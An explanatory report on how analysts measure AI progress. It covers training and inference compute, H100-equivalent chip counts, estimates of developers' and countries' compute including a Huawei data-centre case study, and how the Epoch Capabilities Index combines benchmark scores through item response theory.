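# Measuring AI progress: compute, general capability and performance in single domains

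## What compute, general capability and narrow performance each measure

Analysts measure AI progress to estimate how fast AI systems are improving, which companies or countries are ahead, and what sort of competition to expect between them. They rely on three kinds of measure. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI. *General capability* is a single level of ability that analysts infer from a model's results on many tests. *Narrow performance* is how well a system does at one task or in one domain, such as finding flaws in software.

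Policy arguments already depend on these numbers. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes this partly to people mixing measurements of models with facts about talent, electricity and commercial success, and treating the result as the state of "the AI race".

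### What each number counts

Compute can refer to two different quantities. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An actor's stock of compute is the set of chips it can use at a given time. Analysts usually express a stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

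A large stock of chips does not imply a large training run. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists developers' other uses for chips: research experiments, generating artificial training data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and serving users. Serving users accounts for most of what people mean by inference compute, the computing power a model needs after training.

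Researchers measure general capability starting from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once good models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by fitting many benchmarks at once. From the overlapping results, Epoch AI estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025), so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

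The score on a task measures narrow performance directly. This score can be far from what a general capability score would suggest. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans.

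Some narrow systems have little or no general capability. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the example of small models that the Ukrainian military deploys at scale. These have millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models, and run on hardware about fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Such a system could not get an ECI score, which requires results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI but be very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

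### Inputs and outputs

Compute is an input to AI development. General capability and narrow performance are outputs, which can be observed only after a model has been built and tested. Governments have relied on compute because officials can license, count and inspect chips, which pass through ports and sit in large buildings, whereas intent and use are hard to observe. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 therefore applied special rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though its stated concerns were effects such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

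Gupta and Reddie regard a compute threshold as a category mistake because it misses dangerous small systems and catches harmless large ones. IAPS argues for using compute because it is AI companies' largest expense, is scarce and concentrated, and has correlated with capability for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude. Both claims can be true, because compute can track capability across the industry and still be a poor guide to how any two models compare.

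Epoch's estimates show how loosely training compute tracks general capability. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4.0 × 10^24, nearly ninety times less. Yet Grok 3 scores 138.7 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.3, and their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. The comparison somewhat favors R1 because it is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, a technique that raised scores across the industry from late 2024. Chinese developers may also owe part of their performance to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes. The stronger model's compute is not counted in the weaker one's total.

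A model's capability also depends on when it was trained. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and scores almost 11 points higher. Algorithms and data improved in the two years between them. Analysts account for those gains with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the improvement from algorithms and data. Effective compute explains more of the difference between models than raw FLOP does, but it can't be measured by counting hardware.

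### Speed and position

"Progress" can mean absolute progress, the movement of the frontier, or how one actor stands against another. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models; models without reasoning training have risen by 6 points a year. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

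Relative position is usually measured as a lag, the time between one actor reaching a level of performance and another reaching the same level. Suppose two developers each gain 14 points a year and one trails by seven months. After a year, the lag is still seven months, or about 8 points. Fast improvement by the trailing developer is therefore not evidence that it is catching up.

The answer also depends on whether analysts compare countries, compare companies, or compare open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

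### From chips to test scores

Developers combine compute, algorithms and data to produce a model, and the best-studied link in that chain is the scaling law. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that its prediction error falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, and OpenAI researchers extended the finding to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In outline the relationship is

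L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C the training compute, L∞ the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that researchers fit to the data. Take b = 0.1, a round value for illustration. Ten times the compute then leaves 79% of the removable error, a hundred times leaves 63%, and a thousand times leaves 50%. Each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before it and removes less. Later work on DeepMind's Chinchilla models added that a developer with a fixed compute budget does best with a particular balance between the size of the model and the amount of text.

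A scaling law predicts a model's error on text, which is different from predicting its exam results. Benchmark scores also rise with training compute, but that is a separate observation, and IAPS acknowledges that no one knows whether the trend will continue. Some researchers have reported "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models, appear in large ones, and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones.

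Developers have also changed how they use compute. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. The share used for pre-training, the text-prediction stage that the formula describes, was 67% in early 2024 and is projected to fall to 7% by late 2026. The share used for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, is projected to rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period. If these estimates are roughly right, the classic scaling laws cover a small and shrinking share of the compute.

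Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Among model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks in the study, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation reflects release date, which accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation better than one general index did, though the advantage was modest and reversed under some statistical methods.

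Other work finds the same mixture. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) concludes that most subjects rank models in much the same order as a general trait does, while a smaller set rank them differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge, but the method accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, so the figure deserves little weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives a better example from an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, in which the largest pattern after the general trend was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This pattern was common among Anthropic's Claude models.

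It is not known why scores in different domains move together, and the answer affects how well a general index can represent performance in each domain. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ. Or companies may work on every domain before each release, buying training data for each, in which case the correlation reflects their budgets and priorities. If the second explanation is right, a developer with fewer resources could concentrate on a few prominent domains, especially coding, and neglect the rest. Its scores on well-known benchmarks would then make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

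### What people mean by an advantage

People usually measure AI progress because they care about strategic advantage, meaning an actor's ability to get its way against rivals militarily, economically or by setting the pace of the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses this broad sense, treating AI as a possible foundation of both economic and military power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) attributes the advantage to nations that independently control their own AI rather than those that depend on foreign supply chains.

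Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a state in which the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global dominance, perhaps by disabling an adversary's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of only months could be enough if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the gain in capability would have to be abrupt, since rivals could otherwise keep rough parity through their own projects, and would have to undermine a nuclear power's credible threat of retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that any actor will get so far ahead, partly because of diminishing returns to compute, and relays the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones.

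The word "race" is looser still. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observed that "put a man on the moon" was a comprehensible objective and that nobody has offered a comparable one for AI. Commentators have at least these aims in mind:

- building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental work, before anyone else does;
- bringing AI into armed forces and intelligence agencies;
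- spreading AI through the economy, which RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likens to a marathon;
- supplying the chips, models and standards on which other countries build, one of five races that Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish;
- putting AI into robots, cars and phones, or getting more out of fewer chips, which Brookings sees as the focus of Chinese companies.

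A general index bears most directly on the race to AGI and hardly at all on factory robots.

Even for AI models alone, the three kinds of evidence give very different pictures of the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, including the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. On the ECI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Diminishing returns explain part of the difference between the first two figures, since 16 times the compute produces far less than 16 times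 the ability. The size of the third figure depends largely on its units. Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage of a rating has no fixed meaning. Under the chess formula, this lead of about 40 points means that voters would prefer the American model in roughly 56 of every 100 comparisons.

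## Estimating how much compute a developer or country has

Almost no developer or country publishes a list of the AI chips it uses, so analysts infer compute from indirect evidence. They count chips in a common unit, work out who can use them, divide the total by purpose, estimate the compute used in individual training runs, and adjust for better algorithms. The uncertainty grows over these steps. Estimates of chip sales are typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, while published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty.

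### Counting the chips

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a measure of peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases it on 8-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, because AI companies now use this format widely for both training and inference. Nvidia's specification for the H100 is 1,979 trillion such operations a second. For any other chip,

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

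Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). These figures use speeds on paper, and a chip's real performance can be lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who concluded that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip, performs 60% as well as an H100.

The world's total AI compute can be estimated from chip sales. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

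For a single developer, electricity is often better evidence than sales. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix that Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so a gigawatt supports roughly 690,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100e, or about 75% more computing capacity. Epoch's simulation estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range allows for rounding and for a small chance that OpenAI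 was quoting the power of whole facilities, including cooling.

Spending on rented chips provides a separate estimate. Epoch puts Anthropic's spending at the end of 2024 at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year and its price at about $1.95 per H100e-hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

3.58 billion ÷ (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The same approach gives 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Spending reports cover a whole year, and OpenAI's spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the year-end estimate from spending depends on how fast spending was rising at the time.

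Anthropic's total for 2025 is harder to estimate. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but OpenAI is a competitor and may have been biased. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less because it uses many Google and Amazon chips. The Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported as built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

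Chips that a company has bought may also not be running yet. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's share of the world's working compute is then between 11% and 15%, using the same estimate of OpenAI's own chips.

### Working out who can use them

Ownership is a poor guide to use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google owns about 5 million H100e, around a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It also rents chips to outside customers and uses others for search and advertising, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets well under half of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers could use in December 2025:

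| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google owns far more compute than anyone else, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI are too close to rank by how much they use. One company may be reliably ahead of another even when their estimated ranges overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of two companies that both buy from Nvidia. If Nvidia's total sales turn out higher than estimated, both companies' figures rise together. The uncertainty about DeepMind is different because it comes mostly from not knowing how Google divides its own chips.

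Rental agreements can change these figures quickly. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal shifted the equivalent of half of xAI's end-2025 compute to Anthropic in counts by user, but did not change counts by owner.

It can also be unclear which compute to count as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Epoch leaves them out because OpenAI cannot move them to research. It does count the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

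The same problems are larger for countries. Epoch AI reports that customs records suggest 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from public sources, but a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it. Ordinary sales figures also miss two ways that Chinese companies get compute.

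Estimates of China's compute have to include smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Data Insights*). Epoch AI estimates from several kinds of evidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly 3% of the world's stock.

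The other is renting chips abroad, which was legal when Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* described the practice. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of one such project, worth $2.5 billion. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the 36,000 chips are roughly 80,000 H100e.

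Nobody has a reliable total for rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud companies hold, allows for what American AI companies rent, and estimates that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. If China's own share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 was about 10%, or 2 million, rented chips could add between a third of that and more than four times as much. The 16-to-1 ratio between leading American and Chinese labs includes rented chips, so it depends on one of the least certain numbers in the estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government will not know how China uses this compute until it has something like a "know your customer" rule, which would make cloud companies identify who rents from them.

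### Dividing the total between uses

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, a figure Epoch AI uses in its breakdown of company costs. That is about 60% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

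Only part of R&D compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI found that final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. It found the same at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending as they prepared to go public. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers run so many experiments because they want to be sure their algorithms are right before they commit to a long and expensive pre-training run (quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

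A well-known mistake is to treat the cost of a final training run as a company's whole budget. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek gave a cost of $5.576 million, and many commentators took this as the cost of building a model that could compete with the best American ones. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said in the report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

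The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 is the chip-hours of its final training run multiplied by a rental price, so it cannot be the company's budget. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $61 million, eleven times that figure. The $5.576 million is still useful for comparing V3's final run with another final run at the same rental price.

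### Estimating a single training run

There are two standard ways to estimate the training compute of one model. One starts from hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The other method starts from the model:

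training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6. "Active" parameters matter because many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

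DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both. Its pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. At full speed, the chips would have performed

2,048 × (54 × 86,400 seconds) × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If utilisation was between 30% and 40%, the run took 2.8 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate is therefore

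6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The methods agree if utilisation was about 35%. An analyst who used V3's total of 671 billion parameters would overestimate its compute eighteenfold. Mixing up number formats is a smaller but common error. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and the same run's utilisation was only 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, so a utilisation figure is meaningful only with the peak rate it refers to.

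Each method has a weakness that the other can help reveal. Developers rarely publish utilisation, and outsiders may know the size of a cluster without knowing how long a run occupied it. Epoch AI found that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so an old run's duration is a poor guess for a new one. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula covers pre-training well but can miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many long answers, including some it never trains on.

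A newer model may not come from a bigger training run. Epoch AI's researchers judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published either figure. It probably got comparable gains for much less compute by doing extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, explained the pause in pre-training growth similarly in a post that Transformer cites, and he expected pre-training to matter again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

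OpenAI's launch prices hinted at the relative size of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. Prices include profit margins, so the 60-fold difference doesn't measure relative size, but a difference that large is hard to explain unless GPT-5 is much cheaper to run. An analyst who assumed that each numbered release used more compute than the last would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 used more than GPT-4.5.

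Most of the basic inputs to these estimates are missing for the closed models of 2026. Training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, and the largest run in one Epoch AI summary is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There may be larger runs that aren't publicly known, and Epoch has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If a chart of training compute leaves out the newest models on sale, any trend line that extends to them is an extrapolation.

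In that situation, the developer's total compute at least gives an idea of what is feasible. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half went to R&D and a quarter of that half to one final run, the run would have about 218,000 H100e. Over 90 days at 30% of the 16-bit peak, it would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4. Three of those inputs are guesses, and the result is proportional to each of them, so it could easily be three times too high or too low.

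### Adjusting for better algorithms

The last step is to multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which gives effective compute. If efficiency has tripled since some starting date, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. Efficiency is hard to measure, and the main estimates differ widely.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error on text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is the source of the commonly quoted improvement factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI has also given a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no improvement. Estimates of "catch-up" progress, the yearly reduction in the compute later models need to match a level another model has already reached, range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60.

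Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as performance. Benchmark scores capture the gains from teaching a model to reason through a problem, while prediction error on text does not. But benchmark gains are hard to convert into compute savings. The March 2025 version of V3 used a sixth of GPT-4's training compute two years later, and that saving alone means efficiency rose by √6, or about 2.4 times a year. V3 is also more capable, so an analyst must estimate how much extra compute GPT-4's methods would have needed to match its higher ECI score. If the answer is 10 times, efficiency rose 60-fold in two years, or nearly 8 times a year. If it is 100 times, the rate is about 24 times a year. Comparing the two models can't settle the rate, because no one can rerun 2023's methods at every scale.

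Catch-up estimates are also higher because developers who follow can use distillation, read published methods and aim at existing benchmarks, while their compute totals leave out the experiments that found those methods. The first model to reach a level of capability is also often inefficient by later standards, since its developer was focused on reaching that level rather than on saving compute. Catch-up rates are therefore the right ones for estimating how soon a developer with few chips could reproduce today's abilities, but they would greatly exaggerate how fast algorithms alone advance the frontier.

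The choice of efficiency estimate has a large effect on any forecast. If physical training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year. Epoch's range of 1 to 50 for efficiency growth would give anything from 5 to 250. Comparisons between two developers on the same date are less sensitive to this estimate, because methods that both use cancel out. The efficiency gap between them depends on differences in their methods, which companies keep secret, so raw compute is the more defensible number for ranking developers who publish little.

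### Compute for running models

H100-equivalents work less well for inference. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters and its record of the conversation so far from memory. The chip's arithmetic units often sit idle during these reads. Peak FLOP/s doesn't measure how fast a chip can read memory, which is called its memory bandwidth. For example, Epoch's conversion counts Nvidia's H200 as exactly one H100e, although the H200 has more memory bandwidth and so can serve many models faster.

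The problem is worse for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and reread a growing history as they go. SemiAnalysis calls this kind of inference a systems problem. Operators must store the record of each conversation, move it between chips and send each new request to the machine that already holds it. How they arrange the chips also matters. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that gives the calculation-heavy part of inference to one group of chips and the memory-heavy part to another. This makes much better use of the hardware without changing its peak FLOP/s.

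Researchers have tried several other measures of compute. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once, at acceptable speed, per megawatt of electricity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how much work all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could do if they served a single open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's supply by FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Both results depend on the chosen workload, so a system that does well on one model may do less well on another.

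Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 2026, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Combined with chip sales, the index shows that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. An analyst counting only H100e would have understated the growth in inference capacity by a factor of almost 1.8. Counting only H100e can also distort a comparison between countries if one has chips with much better memory or faster links. Readers can spot this error by checking whether a claim about serving users or running agents relies on H100e alone.

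### A worked case: Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei runs one of China's large AI data centres at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, uses 170 MW of IT power and cost $6.4 billion. Huawei has not published a chip count that would confirm the estimate. Epoch combined satellite images, company disclosures, a model that relates cooling equipment to power, and information about Huawei's chips.

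The images mostly establish when each building started work. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above cooling towers on Building 1 but not on Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so Epoch did not count Building 4. By May its cooling fans were turning, which shows up in satellite images as coloured smears, and cars were parked outside. Epoch then added it to the total:

| Date | Building added | Total H100e | IT power (MW) | Cost ($ billion) |
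|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 | 3.3 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 | 6.4 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 | 8.2 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 | 13.3 |

The last row depends on more assumptions than the others. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. That gives 76,000 chips, which add 37,000 H100e, or about half an H100 each. Epoch assumes the chips will be Huawei's Ascend 950DT because of the timing, and estimates the opening date from how long earlier buildings took. Its projection excludes an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

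Estimating compute from power can be inaccurate if the analyst assumes the wrong chips. At Horinger, 170 MW supports 81,000 H100e, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's figure is about 945 per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips it assumes in American data centres at the end of 2025. An analyst who applied the American ratio to a Chinese site full of Huawei chips would overstate its compute by about a factor of two. Horinger also costs more per H100e, at about $79,000, compared with about $50,000 at Anthropic and Amazon's Indiana campus on Epoch AI's figures.

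According to Epoch AI, Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, compared with the roughly 1.4 million xAI was aiming for. Although this is a fair comparison of the two sites, it is a poor measure of the two countries' relative access to compute. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia provide about as many H100e as all of Horinger, and SpaceX has rented part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

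## Combining many test scores into one measure of general capability

Compute estimates suggest what a developer could build. Analysts test its models to measure their actual capability, but no single test stays useful for long. The original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, according to an older edition of Epoch AI's index data, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. The same model scored 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and a far weaker model would have done about as badly. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Each test separates models over a limited range of ability, so measuring progress over several years requires combining tests.

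### How the ECI turns scores into capability

Epoch AI joins them with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems and has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A steep benchmark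 separates models of similar ability well if they are near its difficulty, but gives little information about models far above or below it.

Epoch estimates every C, D and α together, using only the scores and not release dates, training compute or the developer's name. The steady rise of the index over time is therefore a finding, not an assumption.

The method works because many models have been tested on the same benchmarks. The original data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

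The scores do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. The Rosetta Stone researchers removed this freedom by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead fixes those two models at 130 and 150, so the conversion is roughly

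ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) ÷ (2.65 − 1.81)

GPT-4's 1.60 becomes 125, close to the 126 that Epoch published for it in September 2026.

### A small example

Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, with some results missing:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 38% | not tested |
| Y | 82% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 62% |

Let X and Y be the reference models, at 130 and 150, and assume both benchmarks have the same slope. The formula makes log-odds equal to α(C − D), so the first step is to convert each score s into log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). The scores 38%, 82%, 27% and 62% become about −0.5, 1.5, −1 and 0.5.

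On the easier benchmark, X and Y differ by 2 in log-odds and by 20 in capability, so α is 0.1. X has a capability of 130 and is 0.5 below the halfway mark in log-odds, which is 5 points of capability, so the benchmark's difficulty is 135. On the harder benchmark, Y has a capability of 150 and is 1 below the halfway mark, which is 10 points, so that benchmark's difficulty is 160. Z is 0.5 above the halfway mark on the harder benchmark, so Z's capability is 165.

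X and Z are 35 points apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit also predicts their missing scores, about 5% for X on the harder benchmark and about 95% for Z on the easier one.

The comparison between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y's developer had trained it on problems like those in the harder benchmark, and its score should have been 18%, the benchmark's difficulty would be 165 and Z's capability 170. Y's inflated score would lower Z's estimated capability by 5 points, even though Z's own score was sound. More overlap reduces this risk and allows a separate slope for each benchmark, as in the real index. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment to a common scale.

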